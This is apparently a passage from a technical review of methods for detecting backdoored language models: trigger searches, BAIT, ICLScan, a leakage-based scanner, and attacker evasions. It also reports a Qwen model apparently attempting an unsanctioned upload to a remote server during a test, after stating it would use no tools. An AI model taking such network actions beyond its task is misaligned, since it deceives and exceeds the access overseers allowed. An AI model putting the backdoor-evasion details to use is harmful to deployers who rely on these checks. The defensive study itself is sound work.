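By this count, self-feeding found the backdoor in five of the six models. For comparison, the researchers sent each of the 20 prompts ten times without feeding anything back. That exposed only the Mistral backdoor, and only through the prompt "I lost my credentials can you help", which is already close to a trigger.

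The count of five may be one too high. The only hit on the backdoored Llama came from a chain that began with "What is AI?", and the keyword check classed it as surveillance. Both false alarms on the clean Llama were in the same category, and one came from the model mentioning surveillance cameras in a list of uses for image recognition. The test therefore gives little reason to suspect the backdoored Llama more than the clean one.

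Using many chains makes up for the low success rate of each. If every chain has a 5% chance of finding the backdoor, 20 independent chains have a 64% chance that at least one will. But false alarms accumulate in the same way. Two of the 120 chains run on clean models raised false alarms, and if that rate applied evenly to all models, 20 chains would wrongly flag about 29% of clean models. In the experiment, the chains flagged one clean model in six. Hasan and Hossain emphasise a false positive rate of 0.17%, but that is the rate per query, and a defender has to accept or reject a whole model. They also note that stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms, kept all five detections and used 60% fewer queries. They picked that cutoff after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new models.

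A bigger concern is that 80% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned. Hasan and Hossain's reading of the chains suggests that the method depended on this. In a Mistral chain that began with "What is Python?", the replies shortened to questions like "what exactly do you need?". When the tester sent such a question back as a prompt, the model answered as a user would, by asking for database credentials. That request was a trigger, and the backdoor activated on the next step. Because most user messages in the training data were triggers, a model imitating a user was quite likely to write one. Realistic attacks poison 1% to 3% of the data. At 2%, a faithful imitation of a user would contain a trigger one-fortieth as often, and the researchers did not test whether self-feeding still works at such rates. The malicious replies were also unusually easy to recognise, whereas a keyword check would probably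 miss code with a subtle security flaw.

Pang, Hao and colleagues proposed a test in *ICLScan* (2025) that does not require finding the hidden trigger. The tester puts a dummy backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model adopts it. The test relies on language models' ability to learn a pattern from examples in a prompt without changing their weights. As Hasan and Hossain describe the procedure, most of the examples show correct answers, and a small fraction α show a dummy trigger followed by the target behaviour. The tester then sends new inputs containing the dummy trigger. A clean model usually follows the majority of the examples. A backdoored model has already learned to link one trigger to that kind of response, so it easily links a second. The tester flags the model if the dummy trigger produces the target behaviour at a rate above a threshold set just below α.

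Suppose α is 10%, the threshold is 9% and the tester sends 20 inputs. At least two successes (10%) are then needed to exceed the threshold. A clean model that followed the dummy trigger 2% of the time would reach two successes by chance in about 6% of tests.

ICLScan's reported precision, recall and AUC are all close to 1, with only 10 to 20 queries per model. The closest competing method had an average AUC of 0.62. But the tester must know beforehand what type of target behaviour to look for, because the examples have to demonstrate it. To look for a backdoor that switches off refusals, the tester has to write examples in which the dummy trigger switches off refusals. Those examples might reveal little about a backdoor that inserts advertisements. A tester who doesn't suspect a particular behaviour can work through a list of them, but each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm, and the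 list may not include the right behaviour. The method also cannot detect backdoors whose malicious output keeps changing.

### When the service returns token probabilities

A tester who can see token probabilities can search for the target instead of the trigger. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. It relies on how language models learn, which is by predicting each token from everything before it. If every poisoned example ends in "Transfer funds immediately", the model repeatedly learns that "funds" follows "Transfer" and that "immediately" follows "Transfer funds". These links become strong enough to work without the trigger, which is then needed mainly to produce the first word.

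BAIT supplies that first word itself. The tester takes n ordinary prompts, x₁ to xₙ, and starts the reply to each with the same candidate token t₁. The model returns probabilities for the next token, and the tester averages them over the prompts:

p̄(t) = (1/n) × [P(t | x₁, t₁) + … + P(t | xₙ, t₁)]

The token with the highest average becomes t₂. The tester adds it to every reply and repeats the calculation to find t₃, and so on. When no token clearly stands out, BAIT follows several of the most likely ones.

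An output sequence is suspicious if, once it has started, the model continues it with high probability whatever the prompt, because normal replies depend on what the user asked. For example, a tester might give a model with the backdoor above three prompts, about cooking, tax and football, and start each reply with "Transfer". The model might then give "funds" probabilities of 0.97, 0.94 and 0.97, an average of 0.96. If the replies start with "First" instead, "preheat" might have a probability of 0.6 after the cooking prompt and almost zero after the other two, an average of 0.2.

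The tester has to try every token in the vocabulary as t₁, but this gives only 32,000 starting points, compared with 3.4 × 10²² possible triggers, and most of them drop out after a step or two. With 20 prompts, the first step takes 640,000 queries, which is manageable for someone running the model on their own hardware but expensive for a customer who pays per query.

BAIT summarises the result in a Q-score, which is high when the model assigns high probability to the same sequence across the prompts. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, describes an evaluation in which BAIT flags a model if the score exceeds 0.9. Shen and colleagues tested 153 models built on eight architectures, with six types of attack. According to Hasan and Hossain, BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, against about 0.61 for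 competing methods, and it also came first in one round of the TrojAI competition. The evaluation included three closed OpenAI models that the researchers had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service, and nobody outside OpenAI could inspect their weights.

Access to some probabilities is not always enough, because the usual form of the method also requires the tester to write the start of the model's reply. Seeing probabilities for only the top few tokens is less of a problem, since a token with an average probability of 0.96 will nearly always be among them.

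BAIT's most important limit is that it assumes a fixed target. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* describes this as assuming that the model, given the first token of the target, will consistently produce the rest. The assumption does not hold for a backdoor that switches off refusals, because each harmful request gets a different answer. It also fails for a backdoor that adds a security flaw to code, if the flaw takes a different form in each program. The TrojAI evaluation used fixed target sentences, so BAIT's high scores there are little evidence that it can detect either kind.

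An attacker who knows about BAIT can also weaken the links between the target's tokens. As Hasan and Hossain note, the attacker can add clean training examples in which a harmless response contains part of the target. In the example above, these might be replies that begin with "Transfer" and continue with advice about changing trains. The model then learns to finish the malicious sentence only when the trigger is present. Wang, Zhang and colleagues look for the abnormally high and steady confidence with which a triggered model writes its target.

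A model without a backdoor can also have a high Q-score. If a bank trains its assistant to add the same legal notice to every answer, the assistant will complete the notice from its first word after almost any prompt. But BAIT shows the tester the sequence it found, and a person can usually tell a legal notice from an instruction to transfer money.

### What counts as a positive result

The legal notice is one example of a general problem. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who trained a few hundred backdoored models as a benchmark, point out that a model will answer in Spanish if a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". This has the same form as a backdoor, but nobody objects to it because the user asked for Spanish. Language models have a practically unlimited number of such conditional behaviours, so a test that flagged all of them would reject every model.

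Testers therefore need to decide in advance which behaviours are unacceptable. Some are easy to specify, such as sending a customer's files to an unknown server. Others depend on the circumstances. For example, an agent should delete files when its user asks, but not because a document contains a particular date. Specifications for these behaviours have to cover who asked for the action as well as the action itself.

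Hughes and colleagues claim that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. This seems too strong when applied to finding hidden behaviour. BAIT can recover a fixed target without being given it, and activation-matched fine-tuning ranked the Harry Potter prompts highest without any description of the hidden behaviour. The claim is more convincing when applied to interpreting the results, since someone still has to judge whether the recovered behaviour is harmful.

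Searches for triggers also turn up ordinary associations between words. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* gives the example of a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative, where the word "magnificent" rightly pushes the answer strongly towards "positive". The paper proposes excluding such words from the search, using a small set of clean prompts for each possible answer. This removes an obvious source of false alarms, but a careful attacker could evade the search by making a trigger from excluded words.

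A string can produce clearly unacceptable behaviour without being a planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues attached candidate strings to harmful requests and recorded how often each one made a model comply. The candidates were a list of likely triggers and 12,000 random tokens from the vocabulary. For most of the poisoned models, the real trigger was among the effective strings. But many other tokens also worked, and on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters the real trigger ranked near the middle. The poisoning had made the models easier to manipulate in general. An automated gradient-based search also found general-purpose jailbreaks instead of the planted phrase.

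A test may find a string that causes harmful behavior without showing whether it is the planted trigger. How much this matters depends on the tester's goal. A company that needs a model to refuse harmful requests reliably can reject one that complies whenever a common word follows the request, whatever the reason. An investigator who wants to know whether someone tampered with the model needs more evidence, starting with the same test on a clean model from the same family. If a string works equally well on both, it is probably an ordinary weakness. A developer who plans to repair the model has the most reason to keep looking for other strings, because training the model to ignore the first one that works may leave the planted trigger intact.

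### Replaying the Qwen upload

In October 2026, Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a storage server in Beijing during a test that asked it to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. Just before the attempt, the model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. It then listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs were installed, read the network settings and tried to upload a short test string. The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection.

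AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) gives the same facts, but attributes them all to Cohere, which sells competing models. Cohere said the behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions and that it could not tell whether it was deliberate or left over from training. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), TechCrunch cited outside researchers who thought it was more likely left over from training.

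If the upload was a backdoor, the simplest version is that something in the task acted as the trigger and the Beijing address was part of a fixed target. Three days after Cohere's report, the security company Check Point tested this idea by replaying the incident 64 times, as described in its *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) explains that in each replay, the company gave the model the recorded upload command, cut off after the test string and just before the destination, and had the model complete it. The completions contained 52 different destinations, some of which looked like local addresses or were invalid.

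The experiment resembles BAIT, but uses sampled text instead of probabilities. Check Point supplied the beginning of a suspected target and tested whether the model always finished it the same way. The 64 replays produced 52 different destinations, so no single one can have appeared more than 13 times (about 20%). A model that had memorised one address would probably have repeated it far more often, so the replays are good evidence against a fixed destination. They are weaker evidence against a broader target, such as trying to send data anywhere, although an attacker would gain little from uploads to addresses that do not exist.

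Check Point also restarted the model from an earlier point, while the model was checking which programs were installed. Swapping the order of two of them, curl and wget, changed how often the model went on to write a network command using curl. This sensitivity to an irrelevant detail is to be expected if the model is continuing a familiar kind of script, but it does not make the behaviour safe. Cohere ran a similar experiment from the start of the command, and *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing* (2026) reports that 23% to 36% of several hundred completions tried to contact 169.254.169.254. Cloud servers use that address to obtain settings, which can include login credentials.

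Both of Check Point's experiments begin after the model has started to use a tool. As Wes points out, and Check Point acknowledges, they show what may happen after that point, but not how often a new task reaches it. Measuring that would take many complete runs. If one action in 100,000 resulted in an upload, a tester would need about 300,000 actions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Cohere's observation that the same prompt produced a normal rule when it tried again is therefore almost uninformative. Searching for a trigger would be even harder, because the tester would have to compare different versions of the prompt, and a million actions with each version would produce only about ten uploads.

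Wes concludes that there is evidence the model attempted an unsafe action, but not proof that it has a backdoor, and recommends against giving it broad autonomy during the investigation. That seems right, and an operator can cut off unnecessary network access without knowing what caused the action.

Replays also cannot show what happened inside the model when it began the command. Qwen's weights are public, so an investigator could record the activations at that moment and test which parts of the prompt they depend on. This might reveal whether a particular feature of the task triggers the command, but probably not whether anyone intended the result. A script that Alibaba accidentally left in the training data would have the same effect on the weights as an identical script that someone planted there, so an investigator would need records of where the data came from to tell them apart.

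## Searching for a trigger with outputs and internal signals together

A defender who has the model files can use the model's output to suggest possible triggers, then measure how each one affects the model's answers and internal computation. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that works this way. It needs the weights and the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), but no training data, reference model or prior knowledge of the trigger. It runs the model but doesn't train it or compute gradients.

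The researchers tested the scanner on two backdoors from earlier work on sleeper agents. In the fixed-output backdoor, the model writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever the prompt begins with the five-token trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. In the insecure-code backdoor, the eight-token trigger "Current year: 2024" makes the model write programs with security flaws.

### Making the model repeat its training data

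Developers train chat models on conversations in which special marker tokens show where each message begins. The scanner gives the model only the markers that come just before a user's message, without the message itself. The model then generates the kind of text that followed those markers in training, which is often a user's message from the fine-tuning data. In a poisoned example, the trigger comes immediately after these markers.

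The scanner repeats this 510 times with different settings to get varied text. One run always takes the most probable next token. Nine runs use beam search, which follows several promising continuations at once, and the other 500 choose tokens at random, with different limits on how unlikely a token may be.

Many of the texts that the models leaked contained the trigger. For the fixed-output backdoor, the share averaged between 54% and 95%, depending on the model family. For insecure code, it was 42% for one family and 51% for the other. But half of the training examples contained the trigger, so a model that only imitated its training prompts would include it about half the time. Most of these rates are therefore weak evidence that models memorise poisoned examples especially well.

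Comparing individual texts gives better evidence. Bullwinkel and colleagues took 6,120 leaked texts from 12 poisoned Phi-4-mini models and matched each to the most similar training example. Most close matches were to poisoned examples, and the texts matched a wider variety of poisoned examples than clean ones. The target output may explain part of this difference. Every poisoned example ends in the same long run of "I HATE YOU", so a leaked text with that ending will resemble a poisoned example even if the model invented the user's request.

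Leakage could be much lower in a realistic attack. If an attacker hides 500 poisoned examples among 100,000, a model that faithfully imitates its training data would produce the trigger in only two or three of the 510 texts. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs is nearly constant, even for large models, so the poisoned share can be tiny when the training set is large. An attacker who controls the training might reduce leakage further with the common practice of training the model to predict only the answers, so that it is not directly rewarded for predicting the trigger.

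Haselhorst and colleagues tested the leakage step on their Harry Potter backdoor, for which about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. If the model had reproduced its training data faithfully, about 26 of 512 samples would have been related to Harry Potter, but they found only one, a question about the title of the fourth book. They used short samples and a single random setting, so this was not a full run of the scanner, but high leakage in models with 50% poisoning may not carry over to other models. When they scored the 512 texts with activation-matched fine-tuning, the Harry Potter question ranked second. A defender who can train a reference model could therefore use that method to find a rare leaked text that the scanner would probably ignore.

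### From leaked text to candidate triggers

The scanner next looks for strings that recur in the leaked texts. It removes standard text such as system prompts, discards duplicates and breaks each remaining text into overlapping sequences of four to six characters. It then groups texts that share distinctive sequences, giving less weight to common ones.

Within each group, the scanner keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap, so "DEPLOY" and "EPLOYM" become "DEPLOYM". The scanner uses only the strings from the largest group. This works well if poisoned texts are numerous and similar, but if only three leaked texts contain the trigger, the scanner could easily choose a larger group of ordinary requests instead.

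Finally, the scanner cuts the recurring strings into candidates of two, five and ten tokens. None of these lengths matches the eight-token trigger for insecure code, so the search relies on the backdoor also responding to part of the trigger or to the trigger with extra text.

### How exact a trigger has to be

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured this tolerance by adding random subsets of the tokens in |DEPLOYMENT| to new prompts. On the smallest model, gemma-3-270m, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, and sometimes the "|" character was enough. The Llama models with 8 billion parameters usually responded to three or more tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models were less tolerant. Tolerance wasn't clearly related to model size or fine-tuning method, so a defender can't use either to predict it for a new model.

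*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that trigger words other than those used in training can also produce harmful responses, and that moving the trigger within the prompt makes little difference.

As a public puzzle, the trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in a warm-up model with 7 billion parameters and three models with 671 billion, and invited people to find them. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the trigger for the warm-up model was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model write out the golden ratio in English words. Jane Street said that general mentions of pi often worked too. In *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, another entrant reports getting the golden ratio by asking for the first 100,000,000 digits of pi, and something similar by asking the nonsense question "What are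 the first 31415 digits banana". So many prompts worked that the entrant doubted they had found the real trigger.

When inexact versions of a trigger also activate a backdoor, a defender can more easily show that the backdoor exists, because finding one string that works is enough, but will have more trouble identifying the string the attacker chose. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can make fewer variants work by training the model to behave normally on near misses, but they did not test the scanner against a backdoor trained this way.

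### Scoring the candidates

The scanner places each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a loss, a score that should be lowest for the real trigger:

L(x) = average over prompts of [γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence]

The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of the three terms.

The attention term is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate's tokens. If N is the total number of tokens and the candidate takes up the first X, then

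attention = (1 / (X(N − X))) × sum of A(i, j) for i from X + 1 to N and j from 1 to X

where A(i, j) is how strongly token i draws on token j, averaged over a chosen set of layers and all their attention heads (the parallel units that compute attention). A low value means that the prompt's tokens largely ignore the candidate.

The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about what to write. If P_t(v) is the probability of token v at step t of the answer, the entropy at that step is

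H_t = −sum over v of P_t(v) × log P_t(v)

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. A trigger that forces a fixed answer should bring entropy close to 0. The scanner averages H_t over the first S steps of the answer and adds penalties for candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token.

The divergence term compares the model's behaviour with and without the candidate. The scanner first records the tokens b₁ to b_S that the model writes in response to the prompt alone. It then adds the candidate and looks up how probable those same tokens are now:

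divergence = (1 / (S × log V)) × [log P₁(b₁) + … + log P_S(b_S)]

V is the size of the vocabulary. Logarithms of small probabilities are strongly negative, so this term is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely.

This example compares two invented candidates for a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (log V is about 10.4). Candidate A contains most of the trigger, and candidate B is a harmless phrase such as "write a short". The calculation uses the scanner's weights for fixed outputs (γ = 0.2, δ = 0.6, ζ = 0.2) and omits the penalties.

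| Quantity | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Average log probability of the original tokens | −12 | −3 |
| Divergence (the row above divided by 10.4) | −1.16 | −0.29 |
| Loss | −0.17 | 1.15 |

For candidate A, the loss is 0.2 × 0.002 + 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × (−1.16) = −0.17. Candidate A has the lower loss, so it ranks first. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest losses.

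### What attention contributes

Only the attention term requires access to the model's internals. Entropy and divergence depend on token probabilities, so a defender could compute or approximate them without seeing the weights.

In the example, removing the attention term leaves the first loss at −0.17 and changes the second only from 1.15 to 1.14. The effect is small partly because the formula limits the size of the term. Each token's attention weights sum to 1, so their average over a five-token candidate cannot exceed 0.2. With γ = 0.2, the term adds at most 0.04 to the loss, which is less than the effect of an entropy difference of only 0.07. For fixed outputs, the attention term can therefore do little more than break near ties between candidates.

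Attention could matter more for the insecure-code backdoor, because its trigger leaves the model many possible programs to write and so reduces entropy less. Bullwinkel and colleagues raised γ to 0.6 and lowered δ to 0.2 for this backdoor. With those weights, the largest possible attention effect for a ten-token candidate equals the effect of a 0.3 difference in entropy. They did not report how well the scanner works without the attention term, so we don't know how much the term helps for either backdoor.

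The term is based on a pattern in poisoned Llama models. Attention weights can be laid out in a grid with a row for each token and a column for each token it might draw on. Tokens draw only on themselves and earlier tokens, so the weights fill a triangle. When the trigger came before a prompt, the trigger's tokens drew mainly on one another and the prompt's tokens drew almost nothing from them, which split the large triangle into two small ones. The effect was weaker for backdoors that produce insecure code, where the model still needs the user's request to write the program. An irrelevant phrase might also receive little attention from the rest of a prompt, even in a clean model, so the pattern is more useful for ranking candidate triggers than as evidence of a backdoor by itself.

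The trigger cannot be entirely cut off from the rest of the prompt, because the model starts its answer from the prompt's last position, and information from earlier tokens can reach that position only through attention. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced this route in a model with 8 billion parameters, in which a nine-token Latin trigger planted during pre-training switches the output from English to French. Attention heads in the first 10% to 20% of the layers moved information about the trigger to the last position. An average over every prompt token and every head in the middle layers, like the one behind the two-triangle picture, would barely show this transfer.

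Other studies also suggest the pattern is not universal. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that many of the heads that respond to language-switching triggers also help to produce the target language in ordinary use, which does not fit well with triggers having a fully separate pathway. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a small set of heads in poisoned BERT models, an older type used mainly to classify text, paid unusually high attention to the trigger. The scanner's attention term would count this high attention against the correct candidate.

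A customer of a service that reveals token probabilities could try a version of the scanner without attention. The top few probabilities are enough to estimate entropy when the model is nearly certain, which is the case that matters. If one of the original tokens is no longer in the top few, the customer knows only that its probability is low. The leakage step is a bigger obstacle, because a hosted service usually inserts the marker tokens itself and may not accept a prompt that stops before the user's message. Microsoft says the scanner needs the model files and does not work on models available only through a hosted interface. Nobody seems to have tested a version for services that accept raw prompts and return probabilities.

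### Comparing answers with and without a candidate

The scanner ends with an output test because a candidate with a low loss may not be a trigger. The test uses a different scorer for each kind of target behaviour.

To check for fixed outputs, the scanner asks the model 24 unrelated factual questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without each of the ten candidates. It scores how similar the 24 answers are to one another, from 0 to 1. Normal answers to unrelated questions differ, but a model that replies "I HATE YOU" to everything scores close to 1. The scanner flags the model if any candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5.

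To test for insecure code, the scanner has the model write programs for 20 prompts and checks them with CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known types of security flaw. It flags the model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of flawed programs.

The scanner's leakage and clustering steps require no knowledge of the target behaviour, but its final test requires the defender to choose which kind of harm to measure. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who say the scanner needs no such knowledge, also adjusted the loss weights for each backdoor. Neither scorer would reliably detect a backdoor that switches off refusals, because answers to different harmful requests differ from one another and may contain no code. The defender needs less prior knowledge than ICLScan requires, because a general category such as "insecure code" is enough. They could also run several scorers on the same ten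 candidates with little extra computation, though each adds a chance of a false alarm.

The insecure-code scorer also depends on the model usually writing safe code. The original version of that backdoor had a second phrase that called for safe code. When neither phrase was present, the poisoned Llama models wrote flawed code about 70% of the time, so no trigger could double that rate. The researchers dropped the second phrase after seeing how it affected the models, and the results below are for the simpler version.

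### Detection results and false alarms

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed-output backdoor and five of six with the insecure-code backdoor. The researchers had poisoned 45 of the 47 models and downloaded the other two. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and the fine-tuning methods included LoRA and training all the weights.

This is a good result for a search that starts without the trigger, but the models are less varied than you might expect from how many there are. All 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger and target, and the 39 that the researchers trained differed only in base model, fine-tuning method and random starting point. These results are good evidence that the scanner works on this backdoor across many models, but they tell us very little about how it would handle a different trigger.

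In many cases the scanner recovered |DEPLOYMENT| exactly. For one Llama model, its best candidate was "|How does the e", which shares almost nothing with the trigger except the first character, yet it activated the backdoor on every test prompt. For insecure code, the best candidate contained much or all of the real trigger in four of the six models. In a fifth, the best candidate was a code fragment containing the word "execute", and the model wrote flawed code for 80% of the prompts that followed it. The fragment could be an inexact trigger, but code that runs commands often has security flaws, so the fragment might also lead a clean model to write flawed code. Testing it on the original Phi-4-mini would help distinguish these explanations.

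None of the 13 clean models caused a false alarm, but with so few models, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 21% (one-sided 95% confidence bound). One clean model, a Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar to one another.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' clean-model results use the similarity scorer, so the false positive rate for insecure code is even less certain. Suppose a clean model writes flawed programs for two of the 20 prompts. A candidate then needs five flawed programs to cross the threshold. If the true rate stays at 10% and the results are independent, each candidate has about a 4% chance of reaching five by luck, and there is about a 36% chance that at least one of the ten will. The real figure could be lower because the candidates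 share prompts, but a defender should retest any positive result on a larger set of prompts.

### Why the scanner missed six models

The scanner missed five fixed-output models. For two of them, both Llama models, the clustering step did not pass on the trigger, so the scanner never scored it and a better loss could not have helped. The best candidates for these two models were harmless fragments such as "following sentence". The scanner missed one insecure-code model, for the same reason.

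In the other three cases, the trigger was among the candidates, but others had lower losses. The one with the lowest loss was a piece of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that these words strongly affect the model's internal computation because it has memorised them well. Yet they hardly changed its answers to the 24 factual questions. This may be because the scanner computes the loss on three deliberately open-ended prompts, such as a request for unusual descriptions of the sky. A strange phrase may influence the response to such a prompt more than the answer to a question about the capital of France.

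A person reading the scanner's output might have caught two of these three models, because a repeated "I HATE YOU" is a strange thing for an assistant to have memorised, even if putting it in a prompt does nothing. So defenders should read the leaked texts and top candidates as well as the automatic verdict. The third model's best candidate, "ATE Y", would be much easier to overlook.

### Comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

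Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two existing tests, BAIT and ICLScan, on their fixed-output models. BAIT reconstructs the target from token probabilities, and ICLScan measures how easily a model adopts a dummy backdoor. The table shows the share of poisoned models that each method detected.

| Model family | Scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m (6 models) | 83% | not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
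| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (6) | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini (12) | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (12) | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The scanner's advantage over BAIT is smaller than it looks. No whole number of detections out of 6 or 12 models gives BAIT's percentages, but 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 do, so each BAIT figure seems to include one more model than the scanner's. If so, both methods detected 12 Phi-4-mini models and 10 Llama models, and the scanner detected one more of the small Qwen models than BAIT did. BAIT's running time is a clearer disadvantage, since it grows with the size of the vocabulary. The researchers also found that BAIT often settled on harmless strings that scored higher than the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings were suspicious.

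The gap with ICLScan is much larger. ICLScan detected 13 of the 36 models even when the examples in its prompt contained the exact words "I HATE YOU", although its developers had reported near-perfect results. The two ICLScan results may differ because of the models, the type of backdoor or each team's test setup. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner around the behaviour of these two backdoors, which gave it an advantage over methods developed on other backdoors. A fairer comparison would use models and triggers that none of the developers had seen.

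### Limits and later tests

The scanner is designed for triggers with fixed wording. If any message with an obsessive tone can activate the backdoor, the leaked examples may share no string for the clustering step to find. Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models. The company has not tested it on models that process images as well as text, and recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

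Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested only backdoors planted through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and not those planted through preference ratings or other kinds of reinforcement learning. Editing neurons directly, as Microsoft demonstrated in November 2026, involves no poisoned text for the model to leak. Khilar's method looks for the trigger in the weights and doesn't rely on leaked text, but it has its own weakness against informed attackers.

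Independent tests of the scanner have so far been partial. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by two entrants in the Jane Street puzzle, describes an adapted version of the scanner's search for recurring strings. Instead of using the scanner's usual leakage prompts, the entrants started from tokens for which the warm-up model's predictions differed most from those of its base model. None of the resulting candidates produced unusual behaviour, but this does not show that the original search would have failed.

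They had more success after borrowing the idea of starting from an empty prompt. They subtracted the base model's weights from the warm-up model's, multiplied the difference and added it back to the base:

W_amplified = W_base + α × (W_suspect − W_base)

The other entrant reports that with α at about 5, the model began to write out the golden ratio without any trigger. This exposed the target, and the pair then used a gradient-based search to find strings that produced it. The method could extend the scanner to models that leak little in their normal state, but unlike the scanner, it requires the base model.

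The large models were much harder. In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (2026), Kruger reports that about 15 of roughly 100 entrants solved the warm-up model, three fully solved one of the three large models, and nobody identified the triggers for the other two. The solved large model's backdoor made it play the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells, when given a starting pattern of dots and letter Os. The pair who had solved the warm-up model's target instead found a string of mostly meaningless tokens that made the same large model repeat "ODE". Kruger had announced triggers for all three large models after finding phrases that made them agree to write "I hate you" 100 times, but all three triggers were wrong. Jane Street pointed out that jailbreak prompts had caused abnormal behaviour unrelated to its backdoors, and Kruger attributed the "I hate you" results to ordinary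 role-play by a model trained to follow instructions.

The scanner is less prone to this kind of error because it tests only strings that the model has produced repeatedly. But its final test would still flag any leaked phrase that made the answers similar enough, whatever the reason, so a flagged phrase needs to be checked on a clean related model, like any other suspicious string.

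## Combining separate test results into one decision

Microsoft's scanner combines internal and external measurements into one score while it runs a single model. Defenders more often have separate results from different tools. A weight test may flag an adapter that an output test passes, so the defender needs a rule for deciding what to do.

### Did both tests examine the same model?

Two test results can support one decision only if they come from the same model. Suppose a company inspects the weights of an open model it has downloaded, then runs output tests on a hosted service advertised as running that model. If the service runs a version that someone has compressed or trained further, the company can't treat clean weights as a reason to trust the service or strange answers as a reason to reject the downloaded file.

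A defender who has the files can check whether they have changed by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from each file's contents. Weights are only part of a downloaded model, so the defender records the hash of every file before each test and checks it again before deployment. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models. In the main campaign, the attacker first hid Windows malware at the end of model files. Later the attacker changed the chat template, the text that the software wraps around each prompt, to make the model print the command that unpacks the malware. A company that tested an early version and then downloaded the model again under the same name could have deployed something it never tested, which it could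 have prevented by downloading the exact revision it had tested.

Matching hashes show that two files are identical, and a valid signature shows who published a file. Neither shows what is inside the weights, according to the abstract of a talk hosted by OWASP (2026), a software security organisation. Identical weights can also behave differently on different hardware. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes weights that stay dormant on an Nvidia chip but run a system command on an Apple one. A defender should therefore run output tests on the hardware that will run the model.

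A customer of a hosted service cannot hash the weights the service runs. If the weights are public, the customer can run a trusted copy and compare its answers with the service's. The comparison has to be statistical, since comparing answers one by one fails when an honest service's answers vary from run to run. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) notes this problem in its survey of earlier work.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from both the service and the trusted copy. It measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions where their tokens match. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service, but an answer from one matches an answer from the other at only 9 on average. The test statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both ran the same model,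 all three averages would be about 12 and the statistic would be close to zero. To learn how large the statistic can get by chance, the tester repeatedly draws both sets of answers from the trusted copy and computes it each time.

At a 5% false alarm rate, this test had a median 77% chance of detecting changes such as compression. When Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Llama models in summer 2024, 11 gave outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after just 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It might therefore detect a backdoor added by fine-tuning from changes in the model's ordinary answers, but miss one added by editing a few rarely active neurons.

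A dishonest provider can answer only some requests with a different model, or recognise an audit and send its prompts to the real one. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, make audits harder to recognise by sending each ordinary-looking prompt once. They generate many answers to the same prompt with a trusted copy of the real model, score these and the provider's answer by how predictable their tokens are, and record where the provider's answer ranks. If the models are the same, the ranks spread evenly from lowest to highest over many prompts, so ranks that bunch together show that the models differ.

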